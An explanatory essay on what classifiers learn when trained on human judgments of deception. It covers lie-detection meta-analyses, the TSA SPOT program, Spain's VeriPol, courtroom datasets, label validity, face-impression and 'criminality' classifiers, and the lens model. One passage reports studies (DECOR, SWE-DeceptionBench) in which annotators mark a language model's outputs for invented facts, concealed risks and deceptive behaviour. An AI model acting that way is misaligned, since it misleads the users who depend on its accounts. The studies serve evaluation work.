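# What AI models learn from discredited human judgments of deception and suspicion

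## How human judgments of lying and suspicion become training labels

Many artificial intelligence systems are classifiers, statistical models that learn to sort cases into categories from examples people have already sorted. The category attached to each example is its label, and a developer adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that users have marked as spam. Researchers and at least one national police force have used this method to build classifiers that take in a video, a transcript or a written complaint and return an answer such as "deceptive" or "truthful".

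Lies are harder to label accurately than spam because people are poor judges of lying. In experiments, they distinguish lies from truths only slightly better than chance. It is therefore unclear whether a model trained on their judgments learns to detect lies, to imitate the people who made them, or to do some of both.

Suppose an airport camera records a traveler answering a security officer's questions. The officer finds the answers evasive and marks the clip "deceptive". A developer later gathers thousands of such clips and trains a classifier on the officers' marks. Each mark is a judgment label, a record of what a person concluded about the case. But the developer wants to detect whether the traveler was in fact lying, which is the target property. Known truth is a record of the target property that does not depend on the officer's opinion. If an experimenter had told the traveler to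 lie about the contents of a suitcase, that instruction would provide known truth for the clip. A real checkpoint seldom provides any, because most travelers go on to their gates without anyone learning whether their answers were true.

Training rewards the classifier for matching the officer's label, even when the officer was wrong. The labels' value therefore depends heavily on how often the people who made them were right.

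### How often people are right

The standard reference on how accurately people detect lies is Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. It covers 206 documents, about a third of them unpublished, in which 24,483 people judged the truthfulness of others. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each saw or heard 16 strangers speak for just under a minute. The judges had no special training or instruments. The experimenters had arranged which messages would be lies, usually half of them, so they could check every judgment against the truth.

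On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They identified 47% of the lies as lies and 61% of the truths as truths. Judges called about 56% of all messages truthful, and the gap between the two rates reflects this lean toward belief, which psychologists call truth bias. Results varied little from study to study. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but the extreme values came mostly from studies with few judgments, as one would expect from luck. Accuracy fell to 50.5% when judges had only silent video.

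As Bond and DePaulo stress, an average of 54% is still better than chance. Relative to the spread among judges, the difference between how people rate lies and how they rate truths is larger than most effects that social psychologists study. Judges as a group do respond to something that differs between lies and truths. Each label is a single judgment, though, and the response is too weak to make any single judgment dependable.

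The meta-analysis found no measurable advantage in accuracy for people whose work exposes them to lies. It covered 2,842 of them, including police officers, judges, customs officials, polygraph examiners and psychiatrists. In 19 studies where professionals and laypeople judged the same messages, the difference in accuracy was indistinguishable from zero and very slightly favored the laypeople. Across the wider literature, professionals were a little more suspicious, calling 52% of messages truthful against 56% for others, though that gap was not significant where both groups had judged the same material. On this evidence, a developer who replaced student labelers with officers would get a few more "deceptive" labels but no improvement in accuracy.

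Bond and DePaulo's second analysis, published in 2008 in *Psychological Bulletin*, tested whether averages hide a few gifted judges, whom a developer might seek out and hire. As Science News' *Lie defectives* reports, they drew on 142 laboratory studies with 19,801 judges and corrected for the measurement error that short tests produce. The best individual scored about 75%, which is no higher than the top score that guessing alone would produce among so many people. Judges differed little in skill, but speakers differed a great deal in how credible they seemed, whatever they were saying. Judges believed credible-looking liars more often than they believed truthful people who looked shifty. If the same speakers mislead most judges in the same direction, collecting more labels for each clip will not cancel the mistakes.

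### The airport program

The United States government built a national airport screening program on judgments of this type. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, began testing the program in 2003 and deployed it during fiscal year 2007 as Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, or SPOT. By fiscal year 2012, about 3,000 behavior detection officers worked at 176 airports, and the program had cost roughly $900 million since 2007, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

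The officers worked in pairs. They scanned the people waiting in line, exchanged a few words with some of them, and added up points for behavior that was unusual for that checkpoint. According to TSA, observing an average passenger took less than 30 seconds. A passenger whose points passed a threshold underwent a pat-down and a search of belongings while the officers made casual conversation and kept watching. This took about 13 minutes. If the points passed a second threshold, or if something like a forged document turned up, the officers called the police, who could question, release or arrest the passenger.

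TSA behavior detection officers learned 94 indicators, including signs of stress, fear and deception. The Intercept (2015) obtained the confidential scoring sheet. Fidgeting, whistling and sweaty palms scored one point each; arrogance, a rigid posture and a "cold penetrating stare" scored two; appearing to be in disguise scored three. A separate list of signs of deception included fast blinking and covering the mouth while speaking. The sheet also deducted points for some travelers, such as two points for an apparently married couple who were both over 55. TSA defended the program as one of several layers of security and stressed that no single behavior would send anyone to extra screening. A former manager of behavior detection officers told The Intercept that nearly every passenger would show several of the listed behaviors, and that the sheet therefore served to justify stops officers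 already wanted to make.

To assess the scientific basis, GAO reviewed four meta-analyses in 2013 covering more than 400 studies, a literature that overlaps with Bond and DePaulo's. It concluded that people who rely on behavioral indicators detect deception at chance or slightly better. GAO also examined how consistently officers applied the list. Of the 25 officers it interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret certain behaviors differently. Among 2,199 officers at 49 airports, referrals ranged from none to 26 per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 officers were involved in no referrals over two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything GAO could measure about the officer. TSA replied that airports differ in their passengers, their airlines and how readily local police respond. This may be true, but TSA could not supply the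 data to check it. The Department of Homeland Security had issued a study in 2011 to validate the program, but GAO judged its data too unreliable and its design too weak to settle the question.

GAO recommended that TSA limit the program's funding until it had evidence, but the department disagreed. TSA later cut its list from 94 indicators to 36 and submitted 178 sources to support them, and GAO reviewed each one. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that 137 of the sources were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites. Only 20 reported original research. Three offered valid evidence for the indicators they were supposed to support, and together they covered 8 of the 36. TSA closed the standalone program in fiscal year 2017 and, according to GAO's follow-up, began moving the officers into ordinary screening work.

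### What a "deceptive" label is worth when lying is rare

Laboratory figures overstate how reliable "deceptive" labels are in settings where nearly everyone tells the truth, such as a checkpoint. In most experiments, half the messages are lies. When lies are rare, the same skill at judging them produces "deceptive" labels that are wrong far more often.

Suppose judges screened 100,000 travelers, of whom 1 in 1,000 was lying, and performed at the rates in the 2006 meta-analysis. They would mark 47% of the liars as deceptive. They would also mark 39% of the truthful travelers as deceptive, since they recognize only 61% of truths.

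| | Marked "deceptive" | Marked "truthful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Telling the truth | 38,961 | 60,939 | 99,900 |
| All travelers | 39,008 | 60,992 | 100,000 |

Of the 39,008 travelers marked "deceptive", 47 are lying. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(lying, given a "deceptive" mark) = (0.001 × 0.47) / (0.001 × 0.47 + 0.999 × 0.39) ≈ 0.0012

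The officer's mark raises the chance that a given traveler is lying from 0.10% to only about 0.12%, because it multiplies the odds by 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. In the laboratory, with equal numbers of lies and truths, Bond and DePaulo found that about 56% of "deceptive" judgments were correct. A developer who expected that accuracy from labels collected at an airport would be badly misled. A classifier that reproduced the airport marks perfectly would flag the same 38,961 truthful people.

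Overall accuracy is misleading here. The marks in the table are correct for 61% of travelers, which is higher than 54% only because judges recognize truths more easily than lies and nearly all the travelers are telling the truth. Marking every traveler "truthful" would be correct 99.9% of the time.

Real officers flag fewer than two travelers in five, and a stricter judge makes fewer false accusations, but a traveler flagged by a stricter judge is still very unlikely to be lying. The meta-analysis also measures accuracy by *d′*, which is how far apart lies and truths are on the judge's internal scale of apparent honesty, and finds an average of 0.24. If apparent honesty follows a bell curve of the same width for lies and for truths, a judge with that *d′* who flags only 1% of truthful travelers will flag just under 2% of liars and miss the other 98%. The chance that a flagged traveler is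 lying then rises from 0.10% to about 0.18%.

### The case that people can do better

Defenders of human lie detection object that these experiments test the wrong lies. A student who pretends to have stolen money risks nothing and feels little, and so shows few signs of lying. In *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that people do detect lies when failing to notice one would be dangerous, when accusing someone has few social consequences, and when researchers measure reactions that bypass deliberate thought, such as bodily responses. The psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan told Science News that experienced police officers recognize the high-stakes lies of real suspects far more often than the harmless lies of students.

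Bond and DePaulo answered this objection in 2006. By then, researchers had studied murderers' lies and deceit during criminal interrogations, and accuracy stayed within a few points of 50%. In twenty experiments that varied the speakers' motivation, judges told lies from truths somewhat better when the speakers badly wanted to be believed. The comparison across all studies showed no such advantage, but it did show that motivated speakers looked less honest whether or not they were lying. Viewers of silent video believed 47% of motivated speakers, compared with 54% of speakers with nothing at stake. An anxious traveler with a flight to catch may well count as a motivated speaker.

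Levine (2018) argues in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* that when an experiment fails to find the expected signs of lying, defenders of cue theories often conclude that the stakes were too low, with the missing signs as their only evidence. No result could refute an argument of that form. The objection would be stronger if its proponents defined high stakes in advance. Even a well-founded theory of unconscious reactions would do little to improve training labels, because a label records a person's deliberate verdict.

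Better methods are a more promising defense. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, summarize research in which people reach about 70% accuracy. Some studies use structured interviews, in which the interviewer might hold back evidence until the suspect has committed to a story, or make the interview mentally demanding so that a liar has less capacity to spare. Others use content analysis, in which trained raters score a transcript for features such as the amount of detail. These methods take time, because they require one-to-one interviews or scoring by hand, and Loconte and colleagues note that many regard 70% as too low for real cases. At the imaginary checkpoint, a flag from a method that got 70% of lies and 70% of truths right would raise the probability that a person is lying from 0.10% to about 0.23%. Still, labels that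 are 70% accurate are much better than labels that are 54% accurate, and these results show that the low average describes unaided observers. GAO made a similar point about SPOT in 2013, when it said that research on asking unanticipated questions looked more promising but that the program did not use those techniques.

The evidence against SPOT leaves its accuracy unknown. Hundreds of experiments have found that unaided observers are close to chance at telling lies from truths in a stranger's brief statement, but nobody has put SPOT through a comparable test. Its stated aim was to find people who intended harm, and GAO found little research on whether behavior reveals intentions. GAO wrote that the data from the 2011 validation study could not show whether the indicators work, and four years later it still found that TSA had no data on the effectiveness of its behavior detection. SPOT's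 referrals are in one way worse as training labels than the judgments in the experiments, because they came without an error rate that a developer could put into a calculation like the one above.

### How the judgments reach a training set

Researchers who build datasets for lie detection know about the problem. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) states that truth bias makes people less reliable as annotators, the workers or experts who label examples. Many datasets therefore take their labels from an instruction to lie or from the rules of a game, but others still use human judgment.

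Police records supplied the labels for VeriPol, a program that Spain's National Police introduced in 2018 to find false robbery reports. Its developers trained it on 1,122 reports from 2015. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, one officer with long interrogation experience read and classified all of them over two years, 534 as true and 588 as false. The developers defended the method by arguing that nobody could know the real share of false reports. The official figure was 1 in 25, but they thought the real share must be far higher, because most robberies go unsolved and because the police department best at exposing false reports had classed 57% of its reports as false.

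VeriPol's published error rates were low, at 5 in 100 true reports and 11 in 100 false ones, but they measure how often the program disagreed with the officer who labelled the reports. They show that a machine can learn one man's classifications from the wording of a report, and they would be the same if he had been systematically mistaken. Some of his labels may have rested on outside evidence such as a confession. In a pilot in Málaga and Murcia, 83.54% of the reports that VeriPol flagged ended with the complainant confessing to a lie, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). This is only a partial check. A confession is better evidence than an impression, but it also comes out of police questioning, and the figure leaves out every false report that the program missed. Police ran about 84,000 complaints through VeriPol in its first two years. They stopped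 using it in October 2024, and the Interior Ministry told Civio that the tool lacked validity in court.

SPOT produced similar records. Officers entered their referrals in a database that could hold up to eight behaviors and six signs of deception per passenger, and the 2011 validation study used 247,630 of these referrals. The data are structured like a training set, although GAO describes only a statistical analysis of them.

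Courts are another source of labels. The Real-life Trial dataset consists of 121 short video clips from courtrooms, 61 labeled deceptive and 60 truthful. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), clips are labeled deceptive after a guilty verdict and truthful after an acquittal or a later exoneration. A verdict rests on far more than a glance at a witness, so it is better informed than an officer's mark. But it is still a human judgment, and American courts instruct jurors to weigh a witness's demeanor, which people did poorly in the experiments. The organizers of a public competition in automated lie detection, described in *SVC 2025* (2025), chose the dataset for training and gave entrants facial and sound features extracted from the recordings. *SVC 2026* (2026) lists it again for the competition's second edition.

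Both competitions also used the Miami University Deception Detection Database, which has both kinds of label. Its makers told 80 people when to lie and when to tell the truth about someone they liked or disliked, so each of its 320 videos is known to be truthful or deceptive. The files also include ratings of how trustworthy each speaker seemed. A developer could use the same videos to teach a model about lying or about looking trustworthy, depending on whether they used the instructions or the ratings as labels.

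Researchers also collect human judgments of deception by AI systems. For *DECOR* (2026), two specialists read 600 outputs of the language model DeepSeek-R1, including both its written reasoning and its final responses, and marked where it invented facts, concealed risks or used vague wording to mask a problem. The two agreed closely, and the paper treats their labels as ground truth. The experiments on human liars do not apply directly here, because an annotator who can compare a model's reasoning with its answer has evidence that an airport officer lacks. But agreement between two readers does not prove the labels correct, and human labels can affect results well beyond the responses people read. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deceptive behavior by AI models in software work, researchers labeled 100 responses by hand and used them to choose an automatic judge. They picked the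 language model Kimi-K2.6, which matched the human labels 94% of the time, and the paper's deception rates are based on automatic labels of this kind.

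## When a label measures the property it names

The specialists who read DeepSeek-R1's outputs mostly agreed on their labels, but two people who agree may both be wrong. Psychologists have long faced this problem when testing for intelligence or anxiety, qualities that nobody can observe directly. They hold that a good test needs both reliability, which is how far repeated or independent labelings of the same case agree, and construct validity, which is how far a label measures the property it names.

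An officer who marks a clip "deceptive" in March and "truthful" in June is unreliable. Ten officers who all mark it "deceptive" because the traveler has an unusual accent are reliable, but if accents have nothing to do with lying, their marks don't show whether the traveler is lying. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, associates random errors with reliability and systematic errors with validity.

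### Two accounts of validity

A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" in the early 1950s, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained it. The paper defines a construct as an attribute that researchers assume people have and expect test results to reflect. The question of construct validity arises when no outside measure is good enough to define the attribute.

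Cronbach and Meehl describe a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If the test measured ambition, its scores should correlate with career aims, so anxiety becomes the better interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that ties a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network. A claim about what a test measures gains support as the network's predictions come true.

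They gave expert judgment no special standing in this process. A researcher might check a test of "compulsive rigidity" against the ratings of a psychiatrist who rated one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the man straightened a crooked desk blotter. Straightening blotters may be no better a sign of rigidity than whatever the test counts. Unless someone has already shown that the psychiatrist's ratings are accurate, there is no reason to judge the test by them. An officer's "deceptive" mark likewise needs to be shown to be accurate before it can serve as a standard.

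Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree, measured by the share of the variation in scores that the construct accounts for. Squared correlations can put rough limits on that share. If a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the researchers don't count as part of creativity, at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If it also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that does require creativity, about 36% is relevant. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have made such estimates, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

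In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. They objected that the prevailing theory dealt with correlations and meanings when it should deal with causes and what exists. On their view, researchers validating a test should study how the attribute affects the score, not how it relates to other attributes.

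The two accounts disagree about lie judgments. In Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, people judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be deceptive. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the correlation between label and truth is about 0.08, so lying accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the labels. By Cronbach and Meehl's measure, such labels have almost no validity. Borsboom and colleagues, however, require only that lying affect the judgments. It plausibly does, because the experimenters decided which messages would be lies, and people judged lies deceptive more often than truths by eight percentage points. On this definition, the labels measure lying, though very badly.

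They also disagree about correlations that arise without lying causing the marks. Suppose smugglers happen to favor the last flight of the evening, when tired officers mark everyone more harshly. The marks would correlate with lying even if no officer responded to a single lie. Cronbach and Meehl could reject the marks only after another prediction failed, perhaps at an airport where smugglers fly in the morning. Borsboom and colleagues could reject them as soon as they knew how the officers had produced them. Both ideas are useful to a developer, because the share of variation indicates how much signal a label contains, and the causal account helps predict whether that signal will persist in a new setting.

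Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking into machine learning, where developers who want to predict something abstract, such as "risk" or "merit", must use data that stand in for it. They traced many failures of fairness to a mismatch between the abstract property and the data. In their framework, reliability is the stability of scores across repeated measurements, and construct validity has components that a developer can check separately. Officers' "deceptive" marks would have content validity if they covered every relevant form of deception, including misleading omissions, and convergent validity if they correlated with another measure of deception, such as the result of a structured interview. They would have predictive validity if they predicted related events, such as the later discovery of smuggled goods, and hypothesis validity if they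 supported what researchers already know about deception.

### A label as truth plus error

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express the same concerns as an equation. They treat a label as a measurement and break it into four parts:

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Y_ijt is the label that annotator i gives to case j on occasion t, and μ_j is the true value for that case. Item error, β_j, comes from features of the case, such as a muffled recording or a truthful speaker's nervous manner. Annotator error, ρ_i, is an annotator's stable tendency across cases, such as suspecting everyone. Situational error, σ_ijt, comes from passing influences such as fatigue. For yes-or-no labels, the sum sets the probability of a correct label.

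Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 items from a language task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four people labeled every item, explained their choices, and reviewed their own and one another's answers two months later. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, items differed more (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than annotators did (0.30), and ambiguous items had nine times the odds of a wrong label. When they counted only labels that annotators themselves later rejected, items hardly differed (0.05) and annotators differed a great deal (1.19). The amount of error in a dataset and its apparent source therefore depend on what the researcher accepts as the truth, and here both standards came from the annotators.

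Averaging over many annotators removes much of the error. Lapses of attention cancel out, and so do the habits of strict and lenient annotators, or at worst they shift every case by the same amount. Item error remains, because it affects everyone who labels the case. With enough annotators, the average label for case j settles at

μ_j + β_j + a constant.

Asking more people the same question cannot separate the first two terms, because both stay the same however many people answer. Shared error, which judges have in common, is the hardest kind to deal with because someone who has only the labels cannot tell it from truth. The honest-looking liars in Bond and DePaulo's second analysis are an example, as are annotators who rely on the same shortcut. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may agree because they give too much weight to words that appear in both sentences, or because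 they learned from the same guidelines. To find shared error, a researcher needs evidence from outside the labels, ideally known truth.

### Why agreement guarantees so little

Reliability does put an upper limit on how well labels can track a property. Classical test theory, the standard mathematics of psychological testing, splits a label Y into a "true score" T and random error. The name is misleading. The true score is the average label a case would receive if people could label it endlessly, so it includes shared error. Reliability, R, is the true score's share of the variation in labels:

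R = Var(T) / Var(Y)

Now let Z be the target property, such as whether the speaker lied. Random error has no correlation with Z, so any correlation between the labels and Z must come through T. It follows that

corr(Y, Z) = √R × corr(T, Z).

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the correlation between labels and target cannot exceed √R. Labels with a reliability of 0.25, for example, can correlate with the target at 0.50 at most. Psychologists usually say that validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. On Borsboom and colleagues' definition, a test either measures an attribute or does not, so the rule limits the test's precision rather than its validity.

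There is no corresponding lower limit. If corr(T, Z) is zero, the labels are useless as a guide to Z even when R is 1.

A hypothetical example shows how the gap grows as a developer collects more labels. Suppose that when one judge rates how deceptive speakers seem, 1% of the variation in ratings comes from whether the speaker is lying, 29% comes from features of the speaker's manner that are unrelated to lying but sway all judges equally, and the remaining 70% is random.

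| Judges per clip | Reliability of the average rating | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Using thirty judges raises reliability from mediocre to excellent, but the judgments still correlate only weakly with lying. Almost all the improvement is in measuring how deceptive people look. A developer who saw only the middle column would think the problem was solved.

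Efforts to raise agreement among judges can make their labels less valid. Cronbach and Meehl warned of a similar problem in tests, where high consistency among items may lower validity. If a supervisor trained all officers to flag anyone who avoids eye contact, the officers would agree more often, but they would stop using other cues, including any that had been helping them.

### Four kinds of bad label

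Developers often call all labeling mistakes "noise", but labels go wrong in at least four ways, and the remedies differ.

| Kind of bad label | What determines the label | What more labelers per case would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The target property and chance | The average approaches the truth |
| Systematic error around a real signal | The target property and an influence that labelers share | Chance errors fade and the shared error remains |
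| Proxy for another property | A different property, which may go along with the target | A better measure of the other property |
| Label unrelated to the property it names | Nothing connected with the target | No information about the target |

A single dataset can contain several of these types of error. A proxy can also become an unrelated label when the setting changes. For example, nervousness might correlate with lying in a room where only liars have something to fear, but be unrelated to it in an airport where many honest people are afraid of flying.

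Suppose three groups label 10,000 recorded statements in which a defendant denies a crime. The first group flips coins. The second consists of astrologers who look up the defendant's birth date in a shared rulebook. The third consists of jurors who have sat through the whole trial.

Labelers who flip coins agree with one another only at the rate expected by chance. Their reliability is zero, so by the square-root rule their labels can't correlate with lying. These labels are harmless in one respect, because the developer would immediately notice that a model trained on them couldn't predict new coin flips.

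The astrologers agree on every case, so a model that received birth dates among its inputs could learn their rulebook and match them on nearly all new statements. It would do very well on the usual test of a classifier, which compares its answers with labels it has not seen, and nobody could tell from the score that the labels have no connection with lying. One warning sign would be that a simple construct-blind predictor, given only birth dates, did just as well. If the developer left birth dates out of the data, the same labels would be about as hard to predict as coin flips. An arbitrary rule can therefore look like noise or like knowledge, depending partly on the model's inputs.

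Jurors have an advantage over both groups, because a crime leaves traces, such as fingerprints, recordings and witnesses. These traces influence the verdict, so jurors' labels satisfy the causal definition of validity. But the labels contain systematic error. Jurors who convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt will acquit some guilty people, and they may all distrust the same awkward manner on the witness stand. Their unanimity is weak evidence of reliability, since they deliberate before they vote. A second jury that heard the same trial independently would be a better test. Verdicts become a proxy for deception if a developer uses them to label other testimony, because a guilty defendant can say many true things in a short clip. The Real-life Trial clips, which are labeled by verdict, carry this risk.

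TSA's behavior detection officers combined features of all three groups. They shared a rulebook, applied it inconsistently and, if they resembled the judges in the laboratory, responded only very slightly to actual lies.

### Impressions of faces

Some labels are easy to misread because the same word names both a judgment and a trait. If thirty people say that a face looks trustworthy, their answers are good data about how the face looks to people, but may be no evidence of whether the person keeps promises. "Suspicious" is similarly ambiguous. It can describe a traveler who is doing or planning something wrong, or an officer's reaction to that traveler.

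Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, distinguished the two meanings. They used a neural network to generate about 1,000 realistic faces and asked people online to rate them on 34 attributes, from age and hair color to trustworthiness and intelligence. At least 30 people rated each face on each attribute, for a total of 1,020,000 judgments. The network represents each face as a list of 512 numbers, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to the average rating for each attribute. For most attributes, the sums explained between half and four-fifths of the variation in ratings of faces not used in the fitting, which is close to the limit set by disagreement among raters.

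The researchers state that these ratings have "no necessary correspondence" to the real attitudes or abilities of the people that the images resemble, and that they reflect stereotypes shared by the raters. The faces in this dataset are synthetic, so the ratings cannot describe any real person's character. The attributes exist only as impressions, which the average rating measures very well. One of the 34 attributes was whether the face "looks like you". The model could predict the average answer only to the extent that the raters thought of themselves as looking alike.

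A model that predicts people's impressions well has legitimate uses. Peterson and colleagues can use theirs to adjust a photograph so that its subject looks more or less trustworthy, which helps psychologists study how such impressions arise. They limit its predictions to the general, mostly White, North American population. Even within a population, an average leaves out differences among perceivers. *Face evaluation*, a later review, attributes complex judgments more to differences among raters, and to how particular people respond to particular faces, than to features of the faces. The review, by researchers who had introduced statistical models of face judgments more than 15 years earlier, calls for models of individual raters. Chew and colleagues extend their equation to let each annotator have a separate "true" answer. This makes sense for "looks trustworthy" but not for "lied about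 the suitcase", which has one correct answer whatever anyone thinks.

According to Sutherland and Young (2022), impressions of traits from faces have at best limited accuracy, which makes everyday reliance on them a problem. Such impressions could still have a small correlation with some traits, but that is no reason for a developer to rename a column of impressions "trustworthiness".

In 2020, Lou Safra and colleagues used an algorithm to score how trustworthy faces look in European portraits from several centuries. The scores rose over time, and the researchers treated the rise as evidence about the history of social trust. Even if the algorithm matched present-day viewers perfectly, its scores would only predict how the faces would strike those viewers. Using the scores as evidence about social trust also requires assuming that earlier sitters and painters judged faces in much the same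 way, and that the look of portraits did not change for unrelated reasons, such as a new fashion for smiling. Each assumption needs its own evidence, which a more accurate model of modern impressions would not provide.

### When the label comes from an official record

Wu and Zhang (2016) took labels from official files rather than from people's impressions when they trained classifiers to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They described this approach as free of the biases of human observers, and later defended their work in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. Their data were 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men, cropped to the face. They collected 1,126 photographs of "non-criminals" from the internet. Of the 730 photographs of "criminals", 330 came from published notices of wanted suspects, and a city police department provided the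 other 400. Their best classifier, a neural network, matched the labels 89.51% of the time.

These labels depend more on human judgment than the word "criminal" suggests. A wanted notice records a police suspicion, and a conviction records a court's decision. Wu and Zhang later admitted that taking convictions as ground truth had been "a serious oversight". It is also uncertain whether the men whose photos came from the internet had never committed a crime.

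Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, argue that better records would not help, because the label makes no sense for a face. They imagine five photographs of one person: before any thought of crime, after forming a plan, after carrying it out, after conviction, and after release from prison. A developer who labels all five "criminal" assumes that people are born criminals and that their faces show it, while one who labels only some of them assumes that a plan, an act or a verdict changes the face. Laws also vary, so using marijuana can be legal under a US state's law but illegal under federal law. In the terms of Borsboom and colleagues, the property is a legal status that could not plausibly shape a face.

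Bowyer and colleagues point out that the two groups of photographs came from different sources, so the classifier could have separated "criminals" from "non-criminals" perfectly by detecting any consistent difference between police files and the internet. Wu and Zhang confirmed that the criminals' photographs were government-issued portraits, while organizations such as law firms and real estate companies had taken most of the others for their websites. They had tried to remove traces of particular cameras by adding visual noise, and their network still scored 76.88% with the most noise. But noise would not hide a more relaxed expression, which their own students and colleagues saw in typical non-criminal faces. They also conceded that they had no data on the men's social and economic status, and that controlling for it would probably lower the accuracy.

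Their main statistical defense was to assign the labels at random, as the coin-flippers did, and retrain the classifiers. Average accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence that the classifiers had not simply memorized a small dataset, but it does not show that they had learned anything about criminality. Random labels also break the link between the label and the source of the photograph, so accuracy would also fall for a classifier that recognized company portraits.

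Bowyer and colleagues showed how easily this can happen. They trained a simple classifier to separate police mugshots from a standard collection of ordinary photographs, using 1,721 images of each, and it correctly classified 95.86% of the held-out images. When they then gave it 689 photographs from a third collection, of people with no known connection to crime, it classified 63% of them as criminal.

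Wu and Zhang replied to their critics that machine learning is neutral, and that if experts could remove bias from the labels, a machine would be more objective than a person. The second claim is reasonable, but it assumes that experts can tell which labels are biased, and they lack a way to do so. In *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, Sublime (2024) doubts that cleaner data would be enough. He compares such systems to physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces, and argues that their designers mistake correlations for causes.

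For readers who remain unconvinced, Bowyer and colleagues suggest a more persuasive experiment using photographs of identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record, or pairs of similar-looking people cropped from the same group picture. Either design would greatly reduce the differences between photo sources, but the label would still record who had been caught and convicted rather than who had committed a crime.

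## Which cues judges use and which cues are valid

Someone judging whether a stranger is lying usually has only the stranger's words and behavior to go on. Psychologists call any observable feature that might inform the judgment a cue. Examples include a pause, an accent, and the amount of detail in a story. A misleading cue that sways most judges is one source of shared error. To understand what a set of "deceptive" labels contains, a developer therefore needs to know how much each cue sways the judges and how closely it is related to lying.

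### The lens model

In 1952 the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out the lens model, which separates the question of which cues judges use from the question of which cues are valid. The model puts the fact to be judged on one side, the judgment on the other, and the cues in between. Lines spread out from the fact to the cues and meet at the judgment, like light passing through a lens.

At the imaginary airport checkpoint, the fact to be judged is whether the traveler is lying about the suitcase. Lying may change the traveler's behavior, for instance by making the answers less detailed. The officer notices some of these changes, along with much that has nothing to do with the suitcase, and reaches a verdict. Cue validity is a cue's correlation with lying, and cue utilization is its correlation with the officer's judgment that the traveler is lying. If lying travelers give fewer details and the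 officer suspects people who give few details, the amount of detail correlates negatively with both lying and the judgment, and the cue helps the officer. If the officer also suspects people with foreign accents, who lie no more often than anyone else, accent is an invalid cue that still affects the officer's judgment.

Cues overlap, since a nervous traveler may fidget and stammer at once, so researchers cannot simply add the separate correlations together. They use multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum of cues that best predicts an outcome. They fit it twice to the same cues, once to predict who was lying and once to predict whom the judge would call a liar. The lens model equation then splits the judge's accuracy into three factors:

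r_acc = R_dec × R_per × G

Accuracy, r_acc, is the correlation between lying and the judgments. R_dec is the correlation between lying and the best prediction of it from the cues, so it measures how well the behavioral cues reveal lying. R_per is the correlation between the judgments and the best prediction of them from the cues. It is high when the judge responds to the cues consistently and low when the judgments are erratic or depend on something unmeasured. G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It equals 1 when the judge weights the cues in the proportions that best predict lying, and −1 when the weights have those proportions but the opposite signs.

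Because the factors multiply, accuracy is low if any one of them is low. Even a judge who weights every cue correctly and consistently will do no better than chance if liars behave no differently from truth-tellers.

The short equation rests on an assumption. Suppose liars' voices tremble, judges notice, and the researchers forgot to measure trembling. Then the part of lying that the cues fail to predict will correlate with the part of the judgments that they fail to predict. The full equation has a second term for this, in which C is the correlation between the two sets of errors:

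r_acc = R_dec × R_per × G + C × √(1 − R_dec²) × √(1 − R_per²)

### What sways the judges

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used several meta-analyses to estimate the quantities in the model. They collected 153 samples, comprising 4,638 speakers whose honesty 18,837 other people had judged. They correlated the speakers' behavior, and the impressions speakers gave, with the judges' verdicts, rather than asking judges what they had relied on. This gave utilization figures for 66 cues. For 57 of them, they could also calculate validity, using data from a 2003 meta-analysis led by Bella DePaulo.

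Cues had an average absolute correlation of about 0.25 with judgments of deception but only 0.09 with deception itself. The gap between the two correlations was much smaller for some cues than for others.

| Cue | Correlation with being judged deceptive | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent competence | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Seeming ambivalent or inconsistent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
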